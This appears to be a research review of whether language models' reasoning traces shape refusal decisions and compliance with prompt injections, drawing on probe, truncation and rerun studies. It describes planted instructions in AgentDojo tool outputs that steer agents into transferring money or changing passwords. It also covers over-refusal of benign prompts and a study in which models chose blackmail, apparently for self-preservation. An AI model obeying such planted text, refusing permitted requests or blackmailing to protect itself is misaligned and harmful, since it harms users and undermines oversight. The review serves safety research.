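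The low early score is also limited evidence, because the measurements along the trace come from 196 examples, most of them shortened to three lines of conversation. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest signal before the reasoning, beyond what the text itself provided, but the decision was still much easier to predict after the reasoning.

The researchers also interfered with the reasoning trace to test whether its content affected the choice. When they cut the trace off halfway, the decision differed from the original in 27.7% of cases. When they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, the decision differed in 40.3%. Most of the changes were toward speaking, which is what the model does without reasoning, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. The difference between the two conditions, 12.6 percentage points, is a better measure of how much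 the content mattered. The first half of the real reasoning preserved more of the original decisions than filler did, even though a probe at the halfway point could barely predict the decision.

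## Refusal decisions with reasoning switched on, switched off and cut short

A model's choice to refuse or comply with a request also has two outcomes. Many developers hope that a model that reasons first will notice when an innocent-sounding request is dangerous, or when a dangerous-sounding one is harmless. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this hope in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, but only on single requests. Reruns of agents partway through multi-step tasks produced rather different results.

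The researchers concluded that models largely settle the outcome before they reason or soon after they start, and that the trace is mostly a rationalisation. Their data support the first claim better than the second. If a model settles the outcome in the first few sentences of its trace, the reasoning in those sentences may still have changed the decision.

The study used four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Of the 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak, a set of requests written to get past a model's safety training, and 500 from FORTRESS, which covers national security and public safety. The 2,885 benign prompts came from benchmarks of unnecessary refusal. Four classifiers voted on whether each final response was a refusal, without seeing the reasoning that preceded it. For yes-or-no labels, the researchers counted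 a response as a refusal if at least three classifiers voted that it was one.

The models differed widely to begin with. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of the benign ones. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% of the harmful prompts but refused 44.9% of the benign ones.

### What the first token's activations predict

Ri and colleagues trained a probe on last-layer activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 across the four models. A control classifier trained only on the text of that token scored between 0.50 and 0.60, so the text alone is almost no help in predicting refusal.

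This control is weak because a word that begins nearly every reasoning trace can't predict how the trace will end. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that affirmative words such as "Okay" and "Alright" dominate the opening whether or not the model later refuses. A classifier based on the words of the prompt would be a more useful baseline, as with the tool-call probes, but Ri and colleagues do not report one. It might have predicted many refusals just by recognising which benchmark a prompt came from, because the benchmarks they combined have very different refusal rates. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the benign prompts from OR-Bench and 3.0% of those from CoCoNot.

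Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt. In all four models, the predictions were poor over most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. They think this means the outcome consolidates just before the reasoning begins. But each probe reads only one token, and the activations at a token partway through the request can't reflect the words that follow it, so the jump may only show where the information becomes easy to read.

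An early probe could also be detecting that the model recognises danger, rather than that it has decided to refuse. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), researchers translated a medical model's internal states into words. Concern about safety appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it later refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. An intention to refuse appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14, but in all 14 once the model was generating output. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared and the model complied anyway. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can register a request as unsafe before it decides how to respond.

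A second measure was the distance between the average activations of refusing and complying runs, relative to the spread within each group. It was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace and rose again at the end. Ri and colleagues found the same pattern in five more models, including the larger Qwen3-32B. The dip resembles the one in the tool-call probes' scores and may have the same explanation.

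### Cutting the trace short

To measure how early the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each of these prefixes they sampled eight final responses. If q is the share of the eight that refuse, the continuation variance is the average over prefixes of

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all responses from a prefix agree and 1 when they split evenly. It is 0.44 when seven of the eight refuse.

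The average was below 0.2 in all four models once 20% of the trace was included, and it fell further with longer prefixes. If all prefixes were alike, an average of 0.2 would mean that the less common outcome occurred in about 5% of responses. The average would also be 0.2 if a fifth of the prefixes left the outcome completely open and the rest had settled it.

Ri and colleagues infer that the trace mostly carries out a decision made at the start. The measure supports the claim that the outcome is settled early, but it can't show whether the prompt or the opening of the trace settles it. If four of a prompt's eight traces always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance, every prefix has a q of 0 or 1. The continuation variance is then 0, just as it would be if all eight traces led to refusal. Yet in the first case the prompt left the outcome at even odds, and the trace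 determined it. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing q between traces from the same prompt.

It is also unclear whether later reasoning could affect the answers. In a related test of thinking budgets, Ri and colleagues made the model answer as soon as they had cut the trace. If they did the same here, the low variance shows that the forced answers from a given prefix agree with each other, but those answers could still differ from the one the model would have given after reasoning to the end. The budget test suggests that this sometimes happens, because most of the models tended to comply more often with both harmful and benign prompts when given more of their trace, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to comply less often. Making the models reason past their normal stopping point changed little.

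### How much the opening sentences decide

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) compared refusal decisions across reasoning traces. They tested four models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five complete traces and then five responses from each trace. An automated grader scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The researchers then compared the standard deviation across all 25 responses with the standard deviation among responses that shared a trace. For a prompt where one trace always leads to refusal and another always to compliance, the overall standard deviation is 0.5 and the within-trace standard deviation is 0.

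Holding the trace fixed substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, responses with the same trace had an average standard deviation of only 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined the outcome.

All 25 runs start from an identical prompt, so the model's activations over that prompt are the same each time. The difference between a trace that leads to refusal and one that leads to compliance must therefore come from the tokens the model samples after the prompt. On prompts like these, a probe applied before the reasoning can at best predict the probability of refusal, not the outcome of a particular run.

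Some other prompts led to a refusal in every run, especially with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the trace is irrelevant, since these prompts may produce only a narrow range of traces.

To find out when the outcome settles, the researchers selected 32 prompts for each of two models. On these prompts, the outcome varied from one reasoning trace to another, but each complete trace consistently led to the same outcome. They restored each trace one sentence at a time and, after each sentence, had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the response ten times.

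For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning traces of the larger DeepSeek-R1, whether the model refused was often settled after the first sentence of its trace. One prompt asked for help with identity theft and stolen credit cards. When the trace opened by noting that "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused in all 15 runs. When it opened with the model "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score was 0.98. The results were similar for another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

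The two sentences differ in phrasing, but neither gives a reason for or against helping, so this hardly counts as deliberation. It is still a clear case of mediation. If this model's trace were cut at 20%, the outcome would already be settled, but it would be wrong to conclude that the prompt had settled it.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually over the trace. This is compatible with the low continuation variance that Ri and colleagues measured in the same model, because they averaged over all their prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts where the traces led to different outcomes. The difference from the distilled model may come from training, but the two models also differ in size.

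Two other results fit the idea that the beginning of a trace matters most. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* describes a method that monitors the reasoning and, when the reasoning turns harmful, inserts a short reminder to think safely. The reminder is needed only in the first few steps. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that the traces of four reasoning models rarely changed direction. They seldom explored harmful reasoning, and when they did, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

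### Turning the reasoning off

To measure revision directly, Ri and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without it. They labelled a prompt as refused in a mode if more than half of its runs in that mode ended in refusal. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label in both modes, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

No model improved on both harmful and benign prompts when reasoning was switched on. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more, so they refused fewer benign requests but helped with more harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more, which reduced its help with harmful requests but led to more unnecessary refusals.

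This is good evidence that reasoning did not make these models better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. It is weaker evidence that reasoning made little difference to what they did, because a model that complies more often after reasoning has changed its behaviour even if the change is not an improvement. In the most affected group, up to 30% of prompts changed their majority label.

Majority labels can also understate or overstate the effect of reasoning. If reasoning lowers a prompt's refusal rate from 95% to 55%, the majority label is still "refuse". When the rate is close to 50%, the label can change by chance. Ri and colleagues do not report how often it does between two batches of runs without reasoning.

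They also offer two looser measures. One counts any change in the refusal rate, however small, as an improvement or a decline, and the other averages the changes. Reasoning still did not help on both sides, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception. These measures, too, assess whether reasoning helps, and an average change near zero could result from large shifts on individual prompts that cancel out.

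Many of the prompts may also have needed no deliberation. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some are clear enough for a model to decide correctly at once, and for those, an early and stable decision is not a defect. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every prompt, so its decisions varied too little for reasoning to explain much, whether or not they were right.

### Larger models

Ri and colleagues ran their behavioural tests on models of at most about 20 billion parameters. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) covers 18 models, some of them much larger. Each model's score is its refusal rate on harmful prompts minus its refusal rate on benign ones, so a model that refuses everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In four of five pairs of related models, the reasoning model scored no higher than the non-reasoning one. The exception was DeepSeek R1, which scored 0.71, compared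 with 0.54 for DeepSeek V3.

Most of these pairs are separately trained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The most closely matched pair is the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 235B, which share a base model. Their decisions differed on 13.3% of harmful prompts and 33.3% of benign ones. When they differed, the non-thinking version was right about three times as often as the thinking version. In 78.6% of the cases where only the thinking version was wrong, its trace contained deliberation about the decision as a difficult one. If reasoning caused these differences, it changed many decisions, mostly for the worse.

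The same study tested seven reasoning models with an instruction to answer directly, and only two followed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.52, but o4-mini's fell from 0.45 to 0.22, which suggests that o4-mini needs its reasoning to distinguish the two kinds of request. Each result comes from a single run on 200 prompts.

Anthropic published a much larger comparison in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It used 70,000 harmful prompts whose intent was partly concealed and 70,000 benign ones, many with elaborate justifications. The table gives the results in the standard mode and with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer.

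| Model | Harmless response to harmful prompts, standard | With extended thinking | Refusal of benign prompts, standard | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.25% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.13% | 99.42% | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.44% | 98.35% | 11.69% | 5.32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.05% | 98.19% | 7.15% | 4.87% |

With extended thinking, both Opus models did better on both harmful and harmless prompts, which none of Ri and colleagues' models did. The differences are larger than the margins of error but tiny, because the models were already close to perfect. Extended thinking also more than halved Sonnet 4.5's unnecessary refusals, with almost no loss of accuracy on harmful prompts. So the finding that reasoning reduces one kind of error only by increasing another does not hold for all models.

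These totals don't show how many individual decisions changed in each direction. They are also hard to extend to newer models, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 averages the results with thinking on and off.

### Changes of stance within a trace

Reasoning traces about risky requests often seem to shift between refusal and compliance. A trace may list reasons to refuse, then include a suggestion that the user probably has a legitimate purpose. To test whether these shifts matter, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. Three other models labelled every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral, and the study used the majority label. In a check of the labels, all three models agreed on 64.4% of the passages.

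Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one change from one leaning to the other. For each change, the researchers cut the trace just before it and again after it, and generated 100 final responses from each point. The difference between the two refusal rates measures the passage's effect on the outcome. They called the outcome locked if the refusal rate before the change was already at most 5% or at least 95%.

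Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect, and about three quarters occurred when the outcome was already locked. Of the changes that did have an effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Changes with a significant effect per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
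| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-8B wavered nearly four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, but the two models had almost the same number of changes that affected the outcome. An overseer reading Qwen3-8B's traces would therefore often see what looks like a difficult decision when the outcome is already settled.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that much of the visible reasoning doesn't change the decision, because it tests the effect of individual passages directly. But with 100 responses at each point, a shift in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually not reach significance, so some of the changes of stance counted as having no effect may have had a moderate one. The test also covers only reversals, so it would miss the effect of a first sentence that leaned toward refusal and decided the outcome if the rest of the trace agreed with it.

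### Safety text in the trace, and safety training

If reasoning has so little effect, adding safety considerations to it should not help much. Ri and colleagues tried three methods that do this while the model runs. SafePath starts the trace with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." SafeRemind inserts a question about harmful content when the model's next-token predictions suddenly become more certain. Progressive self-reflection (PSR) stops the model every 32 tokens to check whether the text so far is harmful and, if it is, has the model rewrite the last stretch.

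None of these improved both error rates in any of the four models, though some had large effects. Adding SafePath's one sentence to the start of the trace cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its refusals of benign prompts from 21.2% to 49.1%. In GPT-OSS-20B, it changed each rate by only about four percentage points.

Ri and colleagues present these results as a failure to induce deliberation, and as a safety measure the sentence is indeed crude. But the user's request was the same in both conditions. If it had already fixed Olmo's decision, with the trace merely supplying a justification, five words of reasoning could not have changed so many outcomes. The link from trace to action must be strong in this model, at least for text at the start of the trace. (The model did not write the sentence itself, and may have treated it as something like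 an instruction.)

The three methods also made changes of stance rarer in most cases, by up to 95% in Phi-4-Reasoning. Ri and colleagues interpret this as a loss of deliberation, and they may be right. But a trace that begins by considering safety and moves steadily toward refusal will contain few reversals regardless of how much it affects the outcome.

They then tested six training methods, which alter the model itself and so can't isolate either link. ThinkSafe, for example, steers a model toward refusal so that it writes safety-minded traces, then fine-tunes it on its own output. In Qwen3-8B, this cut compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised refusals of benign prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%.

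That trade-off is poor for many uses, but it isn't purely a shift toward refusing everything, because the gap between the model's refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts widened from 7.1 to 24.5 points. Some of that widening would occur in any model that starts out refusing almost nothing, so it is hard to say how much better the trained model distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones.

*ThinkSafe* (2026), the paper that introduced the method, reports more favourable results. In its tests, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and the model's reasoning scores rose slightly. The paper measured unnecessary refusals on XSTest, an easier set on which Qwen3-8B refuses only about 1% of prompts before ThinkSafe training. Ri and colleagues' benign prompts are much harder to tell from harmful ones, which probably explains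 much of the disagreement.

None of the other training methods improved both error rates either. STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on 1,000 safety-reasoning examples, raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. Methods that train on traces from other sources, such as STAR-1, lowered the first-token probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, while the number of stance changes that affected the outcome stayed about the same. How predictable the outcome is at the first token therefore depends partly on training.

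Two papers describe training approaches that Ri and colleagues did not test. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts, with a reward that discourages unnecessary refusals, and reports that the trained models adapt their behaviour to the prompt. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead trains models to make the safety decision before they reason. It reports that the models refuse harmful requests at a high rate and harmless ones relatively rarely, although in some settings they still refuse a noticeable share of harmless requests.

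## Rerunning an agent from the same point to see what the prompt has fixed

Partway through a task, an agent's prompt includes the results of earlier tool calls, and some of that text may come from people other than the user. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in an email, web page or document that the agent is likely to read, hoping the agent will follow it. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured when agents decide to follow planted instructions. They replayed episodes up to the step where the agent reads the instruction, then ran the agent from that point several times.

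If every rerun from a given point ends the same way, the prompt has probably settled the outcome. If the reruns end differently, the difference must come from something later, because everything before that point is identical. For Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, the prompt settled nearly every outcome with reasoning off and far fewer with reasoning on. This is good evidence that the outcome is often still open when the reasoning starts, but it doesn't show that reasoning leads to better decisions. The effect also varies a lot between models.

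### How the replay works

The episodes come from AgentDojo, a test environment built at ETH Zurich. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also used AgentDojo, and its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the four AgentDojo suites, which simulate a workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across an instruction to do something harmful, such as sending money to an attacker's account.

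Jia and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning and found the step in each episode where the planted text first appeared in its prompt. This gave them just over 500 prompts. For each one, they repeated the recorded tool calls in the simulated environment and checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the original exactly. They then ran the agent from that point to the end of the episode, eight times with reasoning off and four times with it on.

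The study counted a run as compliance if the agent later took a harmful action that included one of the attacker's details, such as an account number or email address. It also reports results from AgentDojo's own stricter check, which counts only attacks that achieve their whole goal. Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down their main prediction, that reasoning would lower the share of the variation settled at read time.

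### Deriving the read-time share

Let p(s) be the probability that the agent complies when it continues from prompt s, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities over all prompts. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance over all runs is p̄(1 − p̄). The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}[p(s)] + \mathbb{E}[p(s)(1-p(s))]$$

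The first part is the variation between prompts, and the second is the average variation among reruns of the same prompt. The formula holds because the first part equals E[p²] − p̄² and the second equals p̄ − E[p²], so the E[p²] terms cancel when added, leaving p̄ − p̄².

The read-time share is the part between prompts divided by the total:

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(s)]}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

Suppose an agent always complies on two of four prompts and never on the other two. The compliance rates are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Each rate is 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance between prompts is also 0.25. V is therefore 1, which means the prompt completely determines whether the agent complies.

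Now suppose the rates are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The mean is still 0.5 and the total variance still 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.16, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085, so V = 0.085/0.25 = 0.34. The other 66% of the variation arises after the agent has read the prompt.

V measures when the outcome is settled, not whether reasoning revises it. If reasoning changed the rates from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 1, 1, every decision would reverse, but V would be 1 both times. If it changed them to 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 instead, V would fall by two thirds, but the more common outcome for each prompt would stay the same. Detecting revision requires comparing the rates prompt by prompt.

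A few reruns give only a rough estimate of each rate. If the true rate were 0.5 for every prompt, V would be 0. But the rates observed over four runs would differ by chance, with a variance of 0.25/4, so calculating V directly from them would give 0.25. Jia and colleagues correct for this.

### What happened when the agent reasoned

Across the four suites, V for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.91 with reasoning off to 0.62 with it on, a drop of 0.29 (95% CI 0.22 to 0.38). The share of prompts with mixed outcomes, where some reruns complied and others did not, rose from 7% to 28%. Under AgentDojo's stricter check, V fell from 0.89 to 0.57.

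| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | Runs that complied | Prompts with mixed outcomes | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 60% → 38% | 7% → 26% | 0.91 → 0.66 |
| Slack | 78% → 67% | 13% → 40% | 0.79 → 0.47 |
| Workspace | 8% → 6% | 2% → 10% | 0.88 → 0.46 |
| Travel | 49% → 44% | 9% → 59% | 0.90 → 0.35 |
| All four | 42% → 32% | 7% → 28% | 0.91 → 0.62 |

The combined 0.62 is higher than the figure for three of the four suites. With reasoning on, compliance ranges from 6% on workspace to 67% on Slack, and pooling the suites counts those differences as variation between prompts. V therefore depends on the set of prompts as well as the agent, and adding many prompts with obvious outcomes would raise it. The drops within single suites, which range from 0.25 on banking to 0.55 on travel, are not affected by these differences between suites.

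V can also be low when most prompts give consistent outcomes. On workspace, 90% of the prompts gave the same outcome in all four reasoned runs, but V was only 0.46. Because the agent rarely complied there, a few inconsistent prompts accounted for much of the variation. Four runs can also agree by chance on a prompt that could go either way. If the agent complies with a prompt 10% of the time, all four runs will agree about two thirds of the time, so the real share of prompts that could go either way is higher than 28%.

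Qwen's recommended sampling settings differ with reasoning on and off, and that difference alone could have made the reasoned runs more varied. To test this, Jia and colleagues ran the banking prompts with reasoning off, using the settings meant for reasoning. V fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. Turning reasoning on with the same settings lowered V by 0.24.

Reasoning also changed which prompts were dangerous. Compliance rates in the two modes correlated at 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed. Some of the gap comes from estimating rates from so few runs, but judging by the reported variances, that would only lower a perfect correlation to about 0.93. So reasoning changed the compliance rates of some prompts by a large amount, rather than just adding noise around the same rates. This is closer to evidence of revision than the fall in V is. The study does not report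 for how many prompts the agent went from mostly complying to mostly resisting, or the reverse.

As with refusals, a probe applied before the reasoning can at best rank prompts by risk. At read time, probes and word-based classifiers trained on other user tasks had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80. Knowing each prompt's exact compliance rate would have given 0.83 to 0.99.

It is harder to tell where in the prompt a direct decision forms. In the usual layout, the tool descriptions come first and the latest tool output last, and on banking a probe came close to its best score only at the very end of the prompt. When Jia and colleagues moved the tool descriptions after the latest output, the probe came close to its best score 30% of the way through, soon after the planted instruction. The new order also cut compliance from 48% to 29%. A sharp rise in a probe's score near the end of a prompt may therefore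 reflect the prompt's layout.

### How much the first part of the trace settles

V doesn't show when the remaining variation is settled. To find out, Jia and colleagues took prompts with mixed outcomes and cut the reasoning of each run at 30%, 50% and 70% of its length. They then had the agent continue four times from each cut. If b is a run and f is the fraction of its reasoning kept, q_b(f) is the share of these continuations that comply. The determined share compares the variance of q among runs from the same prompt with the variation that the prompt left open, adding up both over the mixed prompts:

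$$D(f) = \frac{\sum_s \mathrm{Var}_{b \in s}[q_b(f)]}{\sum_s p(s)(1-p(s))}$$

D is calculated the same way as V, with partial traces in place of prompts. Suppose half the runs from a prompt comply. If four partial traces lead to compliance rates of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each trace fully determines whether the agent complies, and D = 1. If the rates are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, D = 0.34. At f = 0 the agent has written nothing, so the runs from a prompt do not yet differ and D = 0.

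The share of all variation settled by that point is

$$V + (1-V)\,D(f)$$

On banking, D was 0.36 at 30% of the trace, 0.55 at 50% and 0.62 at 70%. Since V was 0.66, the share settled at 30% of the trace was 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.36, or 0.78. It rose to 0.84 at 50% and 0.87 at 70%.

The results on Slack were similar, with D at 0.37, 0.48 and 0.65. For the larger Qwen3-14B on banking, D hardly changed between 30% and 50% of the trace, from 0.30 to 0.32, then doubled to 0.66 by 70%. (Ri and colleagues found refusals mostly settled after a fifth of the trace, but they averaged over all prompts, including those with only one likely outcome.)

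D tests whether reasoning affects action. Two partial traces from the same prompt differ only in what the model has written since, so if they lead to different compliance rates, that text must have caused the difference. The reasoning therefore mediates the decision for these prompts.

The estimates are rough because each setting covers only 32 to 39 prompts. The 95% interval for the first banking figure runs from 0.25 to 0.47. The researchers cut only the reasoning in the step where the agent read the instruction. On Slack, the agent often complied a few turns later, so part of the decision may have formed in reasoning they left intact.

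D also can't show whether the reasoning matters on prompts where every rerun agreed, which were the majority even with reasoning on. Testing that would require supplying a different trace.

### What in the trace makes the difference

The outcome can be settled before the trace shows it. In one banking run, the planted instruction was to change the account password. Halfway through the trace, the agent had searched for last month's bill and called the user's message unclear, but had not mentioned a password or the planted text. Even so, the original run and all four continuations from that point changed the password.

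Whether the agent mentions the instruction is a weak predictor of what it will do. For banking prompts with mixed outcomes, the agent discussed the instruction early in the trace in most of the runs where it complied, but also in nearly half of those where it resisted.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used reruns to find out which sentences in a reasoning trace matter. They gave four reasoning models a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone, apparently to preserve itself. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Models often repeat an idea after researchers remove it, so the team kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the trace.

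Removing statements about self-preservation made almost no difference to how often the models chose blackmail. Those statements were also the easiest to eliminate, usually disappearing after one to four attempts. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the target about his affair, had more effect. The reasoning in a trace can therefore influence the action even when the stated motive does not, so a person reading the trace could easily pick the wrong sentence as the cause.

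### Which attacks and which models

V fell much more under some types of attack than others when the agent reasoned. On banking, it fell by 0.25 with AgentDojo's default attack, in which the planted instruction appears to come from the user. It fell by 0.10 with a second kind of attack, and by only 0.06, with an interval that includes zero, when the attack openly told the agent to disregard its earlier instructions.

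Jia and colleagues suggest that a message that seems to come from the user leaves the agent with two apparently legitimate requests to reconcile, while an open override gives it little to weigh. Reasoning length doesn't explain the difference, because the median trace was between 1,087 and 1,202 tokens for all three attacks.

They haven't tested this explanation directly, and part of the pattern depends on how one counts compliance. Under AgentDojo's stricter check, the attack posing as the user still produced the largest drop (0.37), but the open override came second (0.18) and the remaining attack third (0.10).

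The models differed even more:

| Model, reasoning off → on | Suites | Runs that complied | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% → 69% | 0.81 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% → 51% | 0.53 → 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 62% → 80% | 0.52 → 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 13% → 12% | 0.25 → 0.25 |

Reasoning made the Qwen models less likely to follow the planted instruction, but it made Nemotron and Gemini more likely to follow it. V fell in all of these models except SmolLM3, although the interval for Gemini just includes zero. The interval for Qwen3-14B also just includes zero on the main measure of compliance, but not on the stricter one.

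SmolLM3's outcomes were already erratic without reasoning, so reasoning could do little to make them less predictable. What the model wrote was also only weakly linked to what it did. In one run, it noted that the planted request was unrelated to its task, then transferred money to the attacker in its next call.

All of these models continued episodes that Qwen3-8B had begun without reasoning. If they had started the episodes themselves, they might have called different tools or written different text before reaching the planted instruction, and that history could affect how they respond to it.

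The compliance rates are also much higher than those of today's strongest agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. V is undefined for an agent that never complies and hard to estimate for one that rarely does. Jia and colleagues had a similar problem with DeepSeek-v4-flash, which complied in only one of 120 runs. To apply the method to these models, researchers would need a choice that the models don't always make the same way, such as whether to ask the user a question or proceed.

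### Settled later, but perhaps by chance

A lower V could mean that the agent weighs the conflicting requests and favors one in some runs and the other in others. It could also mean that a long trace involves hundreds of random draws, any of which may change the outcome. Neither V nor D can be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Small random differences can grow into different outcomes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. Runs of the same agent on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then used different strategies. This happened even when the software was set to always choose the most likely token, because the order and precision of the arithmetic can vary. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a single token a "forking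 token" if replacing it with another leads to a very different outcome.

Some evidence suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. If variation just built up over a long trace, the three attacks should have lowered V by similar amounts, because the traces were about equally long. Random draws around unchanged rates also wouldn't explain why different prompts were dangerous in the two modes. The content of the reasoning seems to shift the odds, and sampling then determines the outcome of a particular run.

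Even so, a low V doesn't show that an agent reasoned carefully. SmolLM3 had the lowest V in the table with no reasoning at all. An agent should also never follow a planted instruction, so mixed outcomes on a prompt mean that it sometimes fails. If an agent always resists the instruction without reasoning but resists it only three times out of four with reasoning, V may fall even though the agent has become less safe.

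The result of a single rerun may also be due to chance. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file early in its run and later fixed a bug. When rerun from the same step, it opened the documentation instead and failed. According to the paper, one such pair doesn't establish that the choice of file caused the difference. If the agent succeeded half the time whichever file it read, a quarter of such pairs would still show a success followed by a failure.

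### Why one run per task is not enough

Many benchmarks run an agent once on each task and record whether it succeeded. The read-time share shows how far to trust that record. Two runs from a prompt with compliance rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so averaged over all prompts the chance of disagreement is

$$2(1-V)\,\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

For Qwen3-8B on the travel suite with reasoning turned on, this is 2 × 0.65 × 0.44 × 0.56, or 32%, the same rate as for the calendar assistant's direct decisions. With reasoning off, the two travel runs disagreed only 5% of the time.

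Jia and colleagues also calculated how many runs per task are needed for the majority outcome to have a 90% chance of being the more likely one. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B needed one run on every suite. With reasoning on, it needed one on workspace, three on banking, seven on Slack and 11 on travel. Nemotron needed 17. Anyone who trains a probe on single runs of a reasoning agent is therefore using some labels that record the less likely outcome, up to 21% of them in these results.

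Averages over many tasks are more stable than results on single tasks, because much of the noise cancels out. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the coding model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test cases. The model's overall quality score barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But 16 of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others, while 15 passed every time and one always failed.

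Small differences between averages are still unreliable. On the travel suite, reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance by 4.6 percentage points, but an experimenter who ran each task once in each mode would find that reasoning increased compliance 14% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent's score on the same 500 problems could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of ten runs one picked. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis showed that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

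More recent agents are inconsistent too. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times on each of 50 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed between passing, partial credit and failing across runs. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Variation between tasks made up 78% of the total variation, calculated in the same way as V.

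In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) call this ratio by its standard statistical name, the intraclass correlation. They found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. They note that a low value doesn't by itself make a benchmark bad, since some tasks involve legitimate exploration.

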